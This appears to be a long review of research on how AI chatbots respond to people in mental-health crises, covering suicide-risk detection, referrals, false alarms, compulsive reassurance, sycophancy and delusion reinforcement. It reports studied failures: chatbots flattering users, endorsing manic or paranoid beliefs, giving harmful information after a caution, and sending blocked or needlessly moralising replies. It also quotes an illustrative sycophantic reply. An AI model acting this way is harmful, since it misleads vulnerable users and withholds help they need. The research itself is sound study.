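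The general mental health information that chatbots give still needs improvement. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Information quality, readability, and empathy of AI-generated public mental health information*, put 48 common questions to eight chatbots in February 2026. Psychiatrists rated Gemini 3.0 Pro and GPT-5.2 Think highest for information quality. But the chatbots rarely gave sources unless asked, and none wrote at the sixth-grade reading level recommended for patients in the United States. People without a clinician would have the most difficulty checking such answers.

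They are also the most likely to lose out when an assistant mentions medication only if asked about it. A patient who knows that medication is an option can ask about it and will usually be told about lisdexamfetamine, but someone who has never heard of a drug for binge eating is more likely to ask just what to do, and will usually not hear of it.

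## How reliably do assistants notice danger and direct people to help?

Connecting a person in danger with help takes four steps, and an assistant can fail at any one of them. Suppose a user in Poland writes at three in the morning, "I lost my job today and I'm tired of being a burden on everyone."

| Step | What the assistant should do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Recognise that feeling like a burden can be a sign of suicidal thoughts | It treats the message as a request for career advice |
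| Asking | Ask directly whether the user is thinking of suicide | It guesses, or changes the subject |
| Choosing a response | Fit the reply to the answer, from more conversation to urging emergency help | It offers only sympathy to someone in immediate danger |
| Completing the hand-over | Connect the user to a service or person they can reach now | It gives an American telephone number |

Researchers have mostly measured whether assistants notice danger and how they choose to respond. Researchers know much less about how well assistants question users, because most tests use single messages or fixed scripts in which the user never answers the assistant's question. Tests can check whether a telephone number is correct, but a simulated user cannot call it.

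### Obvious and indirect signs

Models usually respond acceptably when someone states their distress openly, but do worse when the signs are indirect. Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Between Help and Harm* with 2,044 messages from public mental-health datasets, which included forum posts, counselling transcripts and synthetic conversations. They sorted crises into six categories: suicidal ideation, self-harm, acute anxiety, thoughts of violence, drug or alcohol problems (including withdrawal), and dangerous risk-taking. A seventh label covered messages with no crisis.

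GPT-4o mini labelled the messages. In an earlier trial on 206 other messages, its labels had matched those of four human experts slightly more closely than the experts' labels matched one another. Five models then answered each message three times, without system instructions or earlier conversation. GPT-4o mini also scored the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), using criteria that the team's psychologists, practitioners and academics with lived experience had written for each category.

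| Model | Average score, all messages | Harmful replies, all messages | Harmful replies, self-harm messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 4.94 | 0.26% | At most 1.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.92 | 0.51% | 1.92% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 4.75 | 2.79% | 17.51% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.72 | 0.80% | 4.80% |
| GPT-4o mini | 4.55 | 0.47% | 2.88% |

The averages make the models look safer than they were, because 60% of the messages showed no crisis. Grok 4 Fast averaged 4.75 even though more than one in six of its replies about self-harm was harmful. GPT-4o mini seldom gave a harmful reply, but it often apologised for being unable to provide the help the user needed and suggested a professional. The judge usually gave these replies a 3, and 27% of the model's replies about suicidal ideation fell in the middle of the scale. All five models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are less useful now than the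 pattern of failures.

The most dangerous failures came when people asked for information without saying why they wanted it. Models often answered such questions neutrally, although they could label the same kind of message as a crisis when the researchers asked them to. A model that recognises danger in a labelling task may therefore still fail to take it into account in conversation. Grok 4 Fast and Llama 4 Scout sometimes began with a caution and then gave the harmful information anyway. A test that only looked for safety wording could wrongly count these responses as safe.

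Newer models have improved, but they still miss indirect signs of danger. Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026) describes an evaluation in which Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between dozens of models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Leading models were far less likely than earlier versions to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions. However, most were too willing to help with tasks such as writing a farewell note, even when the user's distress should have been apparent.

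Even experts disagree about some messages. In a study by Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, when one expert labelled a message an anxiety crisis, another chose "no crisis" about half the time. A 2026 review of eleven studies, *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, found that chatbots agreed adequately with experts about very low and very high suicide risk but consistently failed to distinguish the levels in between.

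Asking a clarifying question would help most when a message is ambiguous. "I just want it all to stop" could mean that the user wants a bad month at work to end or that they want to die, and they may be able to explain which in one reply. But Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues found that models tended to answer an ambiguous question instead of asking what prompted it.

### Recognising a crisis without acting fully on it

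TIME reported in October 2026 that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to resources (Nix, 2026, *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*). The report was based on *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a study from Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI models. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide, self-harm and related distress. The clinicians also decided what a good reply to each conversation should contain by revising criteria that a model had drafted. This produced 6,901 criteria, each weighted by its importance in that conversation.

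The researchers tested 25 models in 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Three model judges decided by majority vote whether each model's final reply met each criterion. The median model met 71.4% of the weighted criteria, and the best, Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4%. Models were much better at avoiding harm than at actively helping.

| What the reply had to do | Median model | Best model |
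|---|---|---|
| Avoid shaming or lecturing | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful suggestions | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognise the distress | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Direct the user to suitable resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Offer steps that reduce the distress | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Say that it is not a clinician | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The finding about failed referrals concerns conversations in which a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis. In 35.3% of these, it missed at least one criterion for directing the user to resources. That sounds as if a third of users got no referral, but most of them did get one. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these incomplete replies, together with the conversations they came from:

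- 94.5% of the conversations offered some route to human help, such as a professional, a trusted person or a crisis line.
- 82% offered one in the final reply.
- 8% offered none that was adequate for the risk the user had expressed.
- 5.5% offered none at all.

Models offered no route to a human in about 2% of the conversations where they had fully recognised the crisis. When their response to a recognised crisis fell short, they had usually made a general suggestion to seek help when the clinician wanted a specific service or safety step. Rein and colleagues cite a study that found a similar weakness in ten general-purpose models. It used VERA-MH, a set of simulated conversations about suicidal thoughts developed by Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026). The models did best at detecting risk, but none scored above 30 out of 100 on guiding the user to human care.

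Models also did little better as the danger grew. Their average score was 70.5% when the user had thoughts of suicide or self-harm, 70.0% when the user was planning to act on them, and 71.9% when the user was carrying out a plan.

Rein and colleagues studied why models omit things from their replies. They showed 22 models their own reply next to one that met a criterion they had missed, and asked which was better. The models usually chose their own, even though they could almost always tell which reply met the criterion once they saw it. When the missing item was a resource, 39% of the models' explanations explicitly defended leaving it out. Better knowledge of crisis lines would therefore not fix most of the omissions. If the clinicians were right about what to include, which this experiment cannot establish, developers would have to change which replies their models prefer.

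The highest-scoring replies may not be the most helpful, because longer replies have more chances to meet a criterion. Muse Spark 1.2, which ranked first, typically wrote 747 words, compared with 320 for the median model. Adjusting for length dropped it to seventh. The adjustment may overcorrect, because a safety plan takes space, but someone in acute distress may not read 700 words.

#### When the assistant sends nothing

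A safety filter can also block the entire reply. Claude Fable 5 returned an empty final message in 7.5% of attempts. The rate was 34.2% in conversations where the user became increasingly agitated, but only 0.8% in those about planning suicide. Many conversations came back empty in all three runs, which suggests that a fixed filter was blocking the model's text.

The researchers used the model through an intermediary service and could not tell whose filter caused the empty replies, so people using Anthropic's own app may not have received them. Claude Fable 5.1 returned empty replies in only 1.7% of attempts. A test that counts refusals as safe would have given every empty reply full marks.

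### A crisis banner that appeared unpredictably

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. It can display a banner that reads "Help is available" and links to 988, the US suicide and crisis line. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the product between 9 and 11 January, when it ran on GPT-5 mini in thinking mode.

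The researchers wrote seven scenarios about people with suicidal thoughts. Each had two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added objective findings such as blood tests. They sent each of the 14 cases 16 times, varying details such as the patient's race and sex. The banner appeared for only four of the 14 cases. It never appeared in the 160 attempts with the other ten.

Irrelevant details greatly affected whether the banner appeared. For one 27-year-old patient, it appeared in all 16 replies when the message described only symptoms, and in none when the message also included normal blood test results, which do not make suicidal thoughts less serious. The banner also appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for patients who had, although having a method in mind generally indicates greater danger.

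The written replies to the 27-year-old were more consistent. With or without the test results, ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which the study's physicians considered acceptable. The banner offering an immediate hand-over appeared in only one of the two cases. One likely explanation is that a separate safety classifier controls the banner, although the researchers could not inspect the system to check.

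The study's best-known figure, that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, has little to do with mental health. It comes from the main experiment, which used 60 medical cases. The emergencies in that experiment involved only two physical conditions, and severe asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a further test with four textbook emergencies, such as stroke, ChatGPT Health did not under-triage in any of its 128 replies. In Weilnhammer and colleagues' psychiatric cases, by contrast, chatbots nearly always erred towards too much urgency.

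In borderline medical cases, ChatGPT Health's advice changed 13.3% of the time when the patient passed on someone else's false reassurance or alarm, and 3.3% of the time otherwise. This result may also apply to emotional distress, because people who are struggling often say that a friend or partner thinks they are overreacting.

### Reaching someone who can help

*Performance of mental health chatbot agents in detecting and managing suicidal ideation* (Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski, 2025) found that none of the chatbots tested gave an adequate crisis response. According to Scienceline, 24 of the 29 chatbots were dedicated mental-health products and five were general-purpose.

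In one study, researchers sent 29 chatbots the same messages, based on a standard clinical questionnaire about suicide risk, to simulate a user at increasing risk. They then checked whether each chatbot provided emergency contact information and met several other criteria. None responded adequately by the original criteria. Fifteen met a relaxed standard for a marginal response, and the other 14 did not. Many of these products have probably changed since then, but the results suggest that an app designed for mental health may still handle crises badly.

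Wrong emergency numbers were the most common error. Pichowicz told Science in Poland that many apps gave US numbers when the user had not mentioned a location. Even after the user named a country, only just over half gave the correct local number. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, working in Europe, also often received US helplines. They recommend a regularly updated database of local services that lists their opening hours and who may use them.

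This part of the problem should be relatively easy to fix. An assistant can ask which country the user is in and look up the number instead of producing it from memory. It also has to consider the user's situation, since a user who shares a room with an abusive partner may be able to text but not speak, and a child may need help telling an adult.

A hand-over to a human can still fail if the assistant misreports the risk. Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps*, a risk assessment of products for teenagers, describes Alongside, an app that shows school counsellors a dashboard of students' risk levels. In testing, the app labelled at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None". A counsellor who relied on that label could miss a student in crisis.

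### How many users may be at risk

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations containing explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this would be around 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

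The 0.15% is not the share of users in danger, because it leaves out people who hide their intentions and may include people who were writing fiction or never meant to act. OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect and measure because they are rare.

In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that an updated version of GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI had selected these conversations for their difficulty, so the remaining 9% does not measure how often the model fails in ordinary use. OpenAI also decided what counted as the right behaviour. It has since replaced these models.

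Developers can learn more by checking real conversations. Stamatis, Hull and colleagues (2026), a team that includes researchers from Slingshot AI, point out that most safety tests use small sets of simulated messages, and that nobody knows how closely these resemble what users write. They audited more than 20,000 real conversations with a purpose-built mental-health assistant. Outside researchers rarely have the data to repeat such an audit.

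### Why most alarms would be false

When few users are at risk, even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms. In a hypothetical group of 1,000,000 users, 0.15% are at risk. A safety classifier correctly flags 95% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves alone 99% of everyone else (its specificity). It would flag 1,425 users who are at risk and 9,985 who are not.

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
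|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,425 | 9,985 | 11,410 |
| Not flagged | 75 | 988,515 | 988,590 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only about one flag in eight is correct, because 1% of a very large group is many more people than 95% of a very small one. Catching the 75 missed users would barely change this proportion. Raising specificity to 99.9% would cut false alarms to about 1,000 and make nearly three flags in five correct.

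The calculation counts each user once, but a classifier that checks every message has many more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages and its errors were independent, it would flag about 18% of harmless users at least once over 20 messages. Real errors tend to cluster in certain conversations, so the true figure would probably be lower.

#### Interrupting users

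If every flag ended the conversation and displayed a crisis screen, the assistant would wrongly interrupt seven people for each person at risk. Some would be novelists or nurses, and others would be grieving for someone who died by suicide. People whose conversations end this way may learn not to mention suicide.

Asking directly about suicidal thoughts is a much milder response to a flag, and it also gives the assistant better information. Suppose, again for illustration, that the answers clear 95% of the false alarms, but that 10% of the people at risk deny having suicidal thoughts. About 72% of the remaining flags would then be right, but the number of people missed would rise from 75 to about 218. An assistant should not treat a "no" as proof of safety, and should keep information about help available afterwards.

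#### Calling in people

A small service can have a person review each flag, but this is very expensive for a large one. If the figures in the table were weekly and each review took five minutes, a service with a million users would need about 24 full-time reviewers, and one with 800 million users would need about 19,000.

Some smaller services already combine automated detection of suicidal thoughts with people who step in during the conversation. *Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support* (2026), a study by the company Supportiv, examines one such peer-support service.

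Sending emergency services to someone's home requires much stronger evidence than a single flag. If one flag were enough, seven of every eight visits would go to people who were not at risk, and an unexpected visit from the police can be frightening or dangerous. The company also may not know where the user is.

#### Privacy

With human review, strangers would also read the private conversations of nearly 10,000 people who were not at risk. This could discourage the disclosures the system needs to detect, since many people talk to an assistant because nobody else will find out.

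That same privacy can leave a person in danger without help. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old American woman who told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts before her death, but did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend. A company that never involves other people accepts that some users in danger will go without help. A company that does involve other people should tell users beforehand what can trigger a review, and show reviewers only the messages they need.

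### Is a hotline number enough?

It makes sense for an assistant to offer a crisis-line number even when a warning sign is uncertain, because doing so does little harm if the person is not in danger. The assistant can include the number in a reply without ending the conversation or telling anyone else. More intrusive steps are better kept for clearer danger.

Experts disagree about what a chatbot should say when it gives a helpline number. Pichowicz thinks it should state that it cannot help and that the user should seek professional help immediately. His co-author Patryk Piotrowski, quoted in Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis*, suggests that chatbots could identify risk quickly and redirect the person to a specialist at once. This keeps an unreliable system out of a situation it may handle badly.

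*Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) warns, however, that a chatbot that withdraws when someone mentions suicide may discourage them from seeking further help, or make them feel dismissed or abandoned. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues raise the same concern about GPT-4o mini's stock apologies.

The second view seems stronger for an assistant that is already in the conversation. Withdrawing makes sense only if the person then contacts someone else, and the assistant cannot know that they will. It could instead say that it is not a crisis service, ask whether the person is in immediate danger, give a number that works in their country, and keep talking while they decide whether to call.

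Whether a referral is adequate depends on how much danger the user is in. For users at lower risk, Rein and colleagues accepted any route to human help. For users at imminent risk, they required a crisis line, emergency services or an instruction to get someone physically present. By that standard, a correct crisis or emergency number can be enough in an emergency, but a suggestion to consider talking to a therapist is not.

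In about a fifth of the longer conversations that Rein and colleagues examined, the model had offered a route to help earlier but left it out of the final reply. They scored this as a failure. However, OpenAI reports more than 100 referrals in the *Raine* case, which suggests that repetition alone may achieve little. If a user has ignored a crisis-line number several times, the assistant could ask what is stopping them from calling, or offer to help write a message to a friend or relative.

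## When does comfort become false reassurance?

Comfort becomes false reassurance when it leaves someone wrongly believing that they need no help or that nothing has to change. An assistant can do this by playing down a problem that needs care, repeatedly answering the same anxious doubt, or endorsing a mistaken or grandiose belief. However, most people who bring their troubles to an assistant are not in danger, and a kind reply usually does them no harm.

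### Playing down a problem

Suppose the user who has slept badly for three weeks and stopped seeing friends writes, "Everyone gets like this in winter, don't they?" instead of asking whether he has depression. The assistant answers that many people feel flat when the days are short and that he should go easy on himself. The claim about short days is true of people in general, but he will probably take it to be about himself and put off seeing a doctor.

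When a user asks whether his low mood is just winter tiredness, his question already contains the answer he hopes for, and a model whose training favoured agreeable replies tends to give it. If he later mentions missing two days of work, the conversation already contains "winter tiredness" as an explanation.

An assistant can also play down a problem by ignoring it, for example by offering only a breathing exercise to a user who has mentioned three weeks of bad sleep and not seeing anyone. It could avoid this without diagnosing the user by replying, "Lots of people do feel low in winter. Three weeks of bad sleep and not seeing anyone is still worth mentioning to a doctor."

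### Answering a doubt that keeps returning

A woman tells an assistant that she touched a hospital handrail and then packed her daughter's lunch. She asks whether she could have made her daughter ill. The assistant says this is very unlikely and explains why, and she feels better. Ten minutes later she remembers a small cut on her finger and asks whether that changes anything. The assistant says no, just as kindly. By midnight she has asked nine versions of the question.

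The relief a user gets from reassurance can keep their anxiety going, even if every answer is correct. In obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), an unwanted thought causes anxiety, and the person does something to reduce it, such as washing, checking or asking for reassurance. The relief makes them more likely to do the same next time, and they never find out that the anxiety would have faded on its own. No answer can exclude every possibility, so the doubt soon returns in a slightly different form. *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes this cycle as one of several ways in which a supportive chatbot can keep someone unwell.

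Reassurance can maintain health anxiety. Someone with a headache asks an assistant whether it could be a brain tumour, learns that headaches rarely are, and stays calm until the next headache. The answer is accurate, but it leaves the person with the mistaken belief that one more answer will settle the worry.

In exposure and response prevention, a standard treatment for OCD, a therapist guides patients to face what they fear without performing the ritual that would relieve their anxiety. A patient who asks an assistant for reassurance between sessions can undo some of that work without realising that asking is itself a ritual.

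Assistants make it unusually easy to keep asking for reassurance. A husband gets tired, or points out that his wife is asking for the ninth time, but an assistant replies patiently at any hour. If it keeps no memory between conversations, she can start a new one, and the assistant will have no record that she has asked before.

In the *Peer Review File* for the team's later *Nature Medicine* paper, a reviewer pointed out that people who don't know how OCD works usually offer reassurance too, and asked whether anyone should expect AI to do better. The researchers saw a reasonable case for a higher standard, because companies design these products for very large numbers of people and users may treat them as authorities.

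The assistant can answer a factual question once. If the user keeps asking, it could say, "You've asked me this in a few ways tonight, and the relief doesn't seem to last. I don't think another answer will help for long. A therapist can help with worries that keep coming back." This reply describes a pattern in the conversation without naming a disorder. The assistant must still notice when a repeated question contains something new, because people with health anxiety also get ill.

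### Endorsing a mistaken or grandiose belief

A man writes to an assistant at four in the morning that he has slept ten hours in total this week and has never felt sharper. He is about to resign and put his savings into a business. He says his sister is worried, but that she has always been timid. The assistant tells him that clarity like this is rare and that visionaries often make cautious people uncomfortable.

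The reply praises what may be symptoms of mania. It also gives him a reason to ignore his sister, who has noticed a change.

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) traces sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, partly to training. The people who rate a model's replies tend to prefer information that fits what they already believe and conclusions that comfort them, so training rewards agreement whether or not the user's belief is accurate or healthy.

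### SIM-VAIL: testing whole conversations

Many of these replies would pass a test that examined each one separately. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues therefore built SIM-VAIL, which scores conversations turn by turn, and described it in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (*Nature Medicine*, August 2026). The name stands for simulated vulnerability-amplifying interaction loops, conversations in which replies that would ordinarily be supportive reinforce whatever keeps a person unwell.

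#### The set-up

One language model plays a user, the chatbot under test replies, and a third model scores the replies. Three psychiatrists wrote the instructions for the simulated users. Each simulated user has one of five vulnerabilities, and the team's earlier paper gives an example of a harmful loop for each vulnerability.

| Vulnerability | A reply that looks supportive | What it can feed |
|---|---|---|
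| Depression | Calling withdrawal understandable | Further withdrawal and hopelessness |
| Psychosis | Accepting that the neighbours are spying | More elaborate suspicions, held more firmly |
| Mania | Sharing the excitement about plans that leave little time for sleep | More activity and less sleep |
| OCD | Confirming that nothing is contaminated | Relief that rewards asking again |
| Insecure attachment | Promising to care about the user | Greater reliance and more requests for proof |

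Each simulated user also has one of six aims, which they never state openly:

- confirmation that a belief is right;
- permission for a risky action, or help with it;
- reassurance that lets them avoid something they fear;
- a close, exclusive bond with the chatbot;
- agreement that their symptoms are trivial;
- admiration for their suffering or extreme state.

Combining each vulnerability with each aim produces 30 user profiles. Each profile was used in three conversations with each of nine chatbots, 810 in total. The chatbots were Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, Grok 3 and 4, and Llama 3.1 70B, all released between May 2024 and September 2025. A conversation ended after ten turns, each a message and a reply, or sooner if the model playing the user judged that the chatbot had failed. The median conversation lasted eight turns.

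The scoring model rated 13 dimensions from 1 to 10: overall concern, therapeutic quality, self-harm, sycophancy, reinforcement of distorted beliefs, support for risky actions, reassurance and avoidance, dependence, playing down symptoms, glorifying them, medical advice, harm to others, and stigma.

#### How far the scores can be trusted

Twenty-seven clinicians gave 488 ratings of single exchanges. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, their ratings correlated with the model's at 0.49 and with one another's at 0.41, so the model's ratings matched a clinician's about as well as a second clinician's did. Scores for whole conversations changed little when GPT-5.2 replaced Claude as the scoring model (0.91). The clinicians also found the simulated users believable, rating only 1% of their messages clearly artificial.

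The "clinically validated" in the title of *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* needs some qualification. According to the paper's supplement, 16 of the 27 clinicians did not disclose a specialty, and most of the others were general practitioners or general doctors. However, one of the study's psychiatrists separately scored a third of the conversations in full and agreed well with the model (0.73).

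The clinicians' check is weakest for compulsive reassurance. Their instruction sheet included an example of a safe reply, in which a chatbot tells someone with violent intrusive thoughts that being so distressed by them suggests they don't want to act on them. This is accurate and a good first answer. After many repetitions, the reply would be part of the compulsion, but a clinician who sees only one exchange cannot tell how often the person has already received it.

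#### Which users and chatbots did worst

Chatbots behaved most worryingly with simulated users who had psychosis or mania, and least worryingly with those who had OCD. Scores for worrying behavior were highest when users wanted admiration for an extreme state, an exclusive bond, or help with something risky, and lowest when they wanted reassurance. The low scores for OCD and reassurance are weak evidence of good care, because the scale measures danger, and telling someone that a handrail is safe doesn't look dangerous. Chatbots did worse with OCD when the user wanted to rely on them or asked for help making rituals more efficient.

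Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score for concerning behaviour (1.02), followed by GPT-5 (3.02), and Grok 4 had the highest. Newer versions generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. Scores also varied widely between users. Grok 3 and 4 were close to the other chatbots when the user had OCD, but far worse when the user was manic.

Claude models also played the users and scored the replies, which might have favoured Claude. When the researchers used GPT-5 for both tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose to 1.9. They compared this with the other chatbots' scores from the original audit, so Claude's lead is probably real but its size is uncertain.

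These scores don't measure how often such replies occur in ordinary use. The University of Oxford, where some of the researchers work, describes SIM-VAIL as a deliberate stress test because its simulated users try to draw out bad replies.

#### How risk grew, and what one message changed

Concerning behaviour by the chatbot increased as conversations went on, fastest with mania and psychosis. Some conversations stayed safe throughout, and others worsened gradually. In a third group, the chatbot showed concerning behaviour soon after the first turn and continued to do so. In a fourth, it showed concerning behaviour but then recovered.

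Ten turns is short compared with the thousands of messages some users exchange with a chatbot. One reviewer also objected that an early version of the analysis carried the last score forward when a conversation stopped early, which could have hidden later recoveries.

The researchers then tested whether changing one message would help. In each of 482 conversations, they found the first chatbot reply that scored at least 7 for concern. Replacing the user's preceding message with a calmer one made that reply much safer. Replacing the reply itself with a safer one improved the chatbot's later replies by about 0.4 to 0.7 points over the next five turns. This improvement was small but lasted, which is a good reason to intervene early.

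#### Can reducing one risk raise another?

The team's earlier paper said that reducing one kind of harm could make another worse. The published version says only that this may happen, for example if a developer makes a chatbot more empathetic to prevent overt harm and users then become more dependent on it. The team did not test this.

In these data, the risks mostly rose and fell together. One pattern, running from good therapeutic quality to sycophancy, belief reinforcement and support for risky actions, explained 62.4% of the variation in scores. A second explained 8.5% and separated dependence and reassurance from stigma and harm to others. A chatbot can therefore score well on one kind of harm and badly on another, but this doesn't show that fixing one causes the other.

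Anthropic reports a trade-off in Claude Sonnet 5, which was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, meaning excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising ones. A user who feels lectured may be less willing to mention the problem again.

### Sycophancy in everyday advice

SIM-VAIL also compared vulnerable users with psychologically healthy users, who had the same six aims but everyday problems. The healthy users wanted approval for putting off a difficult email, leaving a job on impulse or overspending. Chatbots' replies to them were rated significantly less concerning than replies to vulnerable users.

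This does not show that chatbots flatter healthy people less. Agreeing that an email can wait is less dangerous than agreeing that medication can wait, even if the chatbot is equally sycophantic. A direct test of sycophancy would give the chatbot two accounts of the same quarrel with the same facts, one from a user who is sure they were right and one from a user who fears they were unfair. If the advice differed, the chatbot would be telling users what they hope to hear.

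Relationship advice is especially prone to false reassurance because the assistant hears only one side. Some of SIM-VAIL's users with insecure attachment called their jealousy a justified response to a partner's behaviour, or wanted approval for checking what the partner did online. A chatbot that sympathises with the jealousy may also endorse the checking. Dohnány and colleagues note that models tend to abandon their first answer too readily when a user challenges it, so an assistant that starts with good advice may not keep to it.

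### Can a model and a user strengthen each other's beliefs?

Psychiatrists use the term *folie à deux* for a delusion that two people share and reinforce. Dohnány and colleagues argue that something similar can happen between a user and a chatbot. The user mentions a suspicion, the chatbot treats it as reasonable, and the user becomes more certain and writes about it at greater length. The chatbot bases its next reply on those messages, so it becomes more likely to agree again. Meanwhile, the user may spend less time with people who would disagree.

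People with psychosis are expected to be more vulnerable to a model that adapts to their beliefs, because they tend to form firm beliefs on little evidence and are more often isolated. Longer memory and personalisation are expected to make the problem worse, because they give the model more of a user's beliefs to adapt to.

In an illustrative simulation, GPT-4o mini played both sides of 300 conversations. Each began with a user wondering whether colleagues had deliberately left them out of a lunch. Another copy of the model rated how paranoid every message was. A more paranoid message from either side predicted a more paranoid reply from the other, and the user influenced the chatbot more than the chatbot influenced the user (0.52 against 0.37).

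This is weak evidence about people because one model played every role and scored the results, and the researchers had instructed the chatbots to use response styles that might develop over long conversations. SIM-VAIL tests part of the argument better. A reviewer suggested that its rising scores could come from chatbots that escalate regardless of what the user does. The rewriting experiment makes this unlikely, because chatbots became much safer when the user's message was calmer.

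There is still little evidence that safer replies influence what users do next. In SIM-VAIL, simulated users pushed towards their aims only very slightly less after a safer reply, but they were instructed to keep pushing. Real people might respond more or less than the simulated users did.

#### Do chatbots cause delusions?

News reports have described people who became delusional or violent during intense chatbot use. *Technological folie à deux*, by Dohnány and colleagues, describes similar patterns that two of its psychiatrist co-authors have seen in British clinics among people with emerging psychosis or mania. These cases suggest that a chatbot can become part of a delusion, but they cannot establish that the person would otherwise have stayed well. The paper also cautions that causes are hard to infer from anecdotes.

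The illness could also cause the heavy chatbot use. People entering a manic episode sleep less and talk more, so a week of all-night conversations may be an early symptom. Some cases will also be coincidence. About 3% of people experience psychosis at some point in their lives, so some will first become ill while using a popular chatbot, whatever it tells them.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of a psychotic or manic emergency. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 people. This is a rough guide to how many people may need a careful reply, but it doesn't measure how many became ill because of ChatGPT.

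There is good evidence that some models reinforce delusional beliefs when a simulated user presses them. It is plausible that this makes some people's illness worse, but it is unknown whether it causes delusions in people who would otherwise have stayed well. Simulations cannot settle either question because they don't involve real people's beliefs. Researchers would need to follow real users, record when symptoms began, and compare people whose assistants endorsed their beliefs with similar people whose assistants did not.

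### Why a reply that suits most people can harm someone else

Garcia, Chua and Brah (2025) argue in *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry* that a model can respond appropriately to most people and still harm an unusual reader. Models produce replies that are typical of their training, and most readers interpret those replies in the typical way. If someone writes, "The cartel is after me. What should I do?", advice to call the police or hide is usually sensible. But a man with undertreated paranoid schizophrenia would take the same advice as confirmation that the cartel is after him.

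Readers can also find unusual meanings in harmless words. Most people would take "do everyone a favour, please" as a request for help, but someone with paranoia might read it as a threat.

More accurate models would not remove this risk. An assistant usually cannot check whether a cartel is involved, and many harmful replies are questions or encouragement, which are neither true nor false. Training on conversations with psychiatric patients should help, but patients with the same diagnosis vary widely. Garcia and colleagues cite a count of up to 227 possible symptom combinations in major depression.

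What comforts a person also depends on their circumstances. Garcia and colleagues imagine a patient prone to anxiety and paranoia who fears running out of medication during a snowstorm, while the partner who usually calms them is stranded at work. An assistant given the diagnosis but not the situation might suggest contacting the partner, which could make the patient feel more alone. It could ask for details first, but people in a crisis cannot always explain what is wrong.

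Human therapists also rely on patterns, so the difference is partly one of degree. Garcia and colleagues do not reject chatbots, and they concede that the patient in the snowstorm could not have seen a therapist either. They want developers to start with closely supervised, low-risk uses, such as support for mild depression or anxiety, and to gather new evidence before extending a chatbot to another group.

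In SIM-VAIL, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored close to the minimum across all 30 profiles, which suggests that a model can handle many unusual users well. But those profiles follow the core features of well-known conditions, so they provide little evidence about people who don't fit such a description, the group Garcia and colleagues worry about most.

### Developers' results on delusion and mania

OpenAI and Anthropic both report substantial improvement in their newer models. In the October 2025 announcement, OpenAI said experts found 39% fewer undesired replies from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult mental-health conversations. It also said the updated model behaved as intended 92% of the time on a separate automated test of more than 1,000 such conversations. Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users* reports that its Claude 4.5 models, released in late 2025, scored 70% to 85% lower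 than Claude Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and encouragement of delusions.

OpenAI chose difficult conversations, as it did for its suicide tests, so the 92% does not measure the success rate in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes one check, that a model produces no prohibited content when a user shows signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. A reply can pass that check and still be poor support, for example by cheerfully changing the subject.

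Newer models have continued to improve, though not uniformly. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that this 2026 model responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in severe scenarios where the danger comes from the wider context rather than an explicit request. Cases of delusion and mania often fit this description, but the result also covers other kinds of harm. Anthropic reports mixed results for Claude Mythos 5.1 compared with Mythos 5 on its standard safety tests, which include user wellbeing.

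### How to acknowledge a feeling without endorsing a belief

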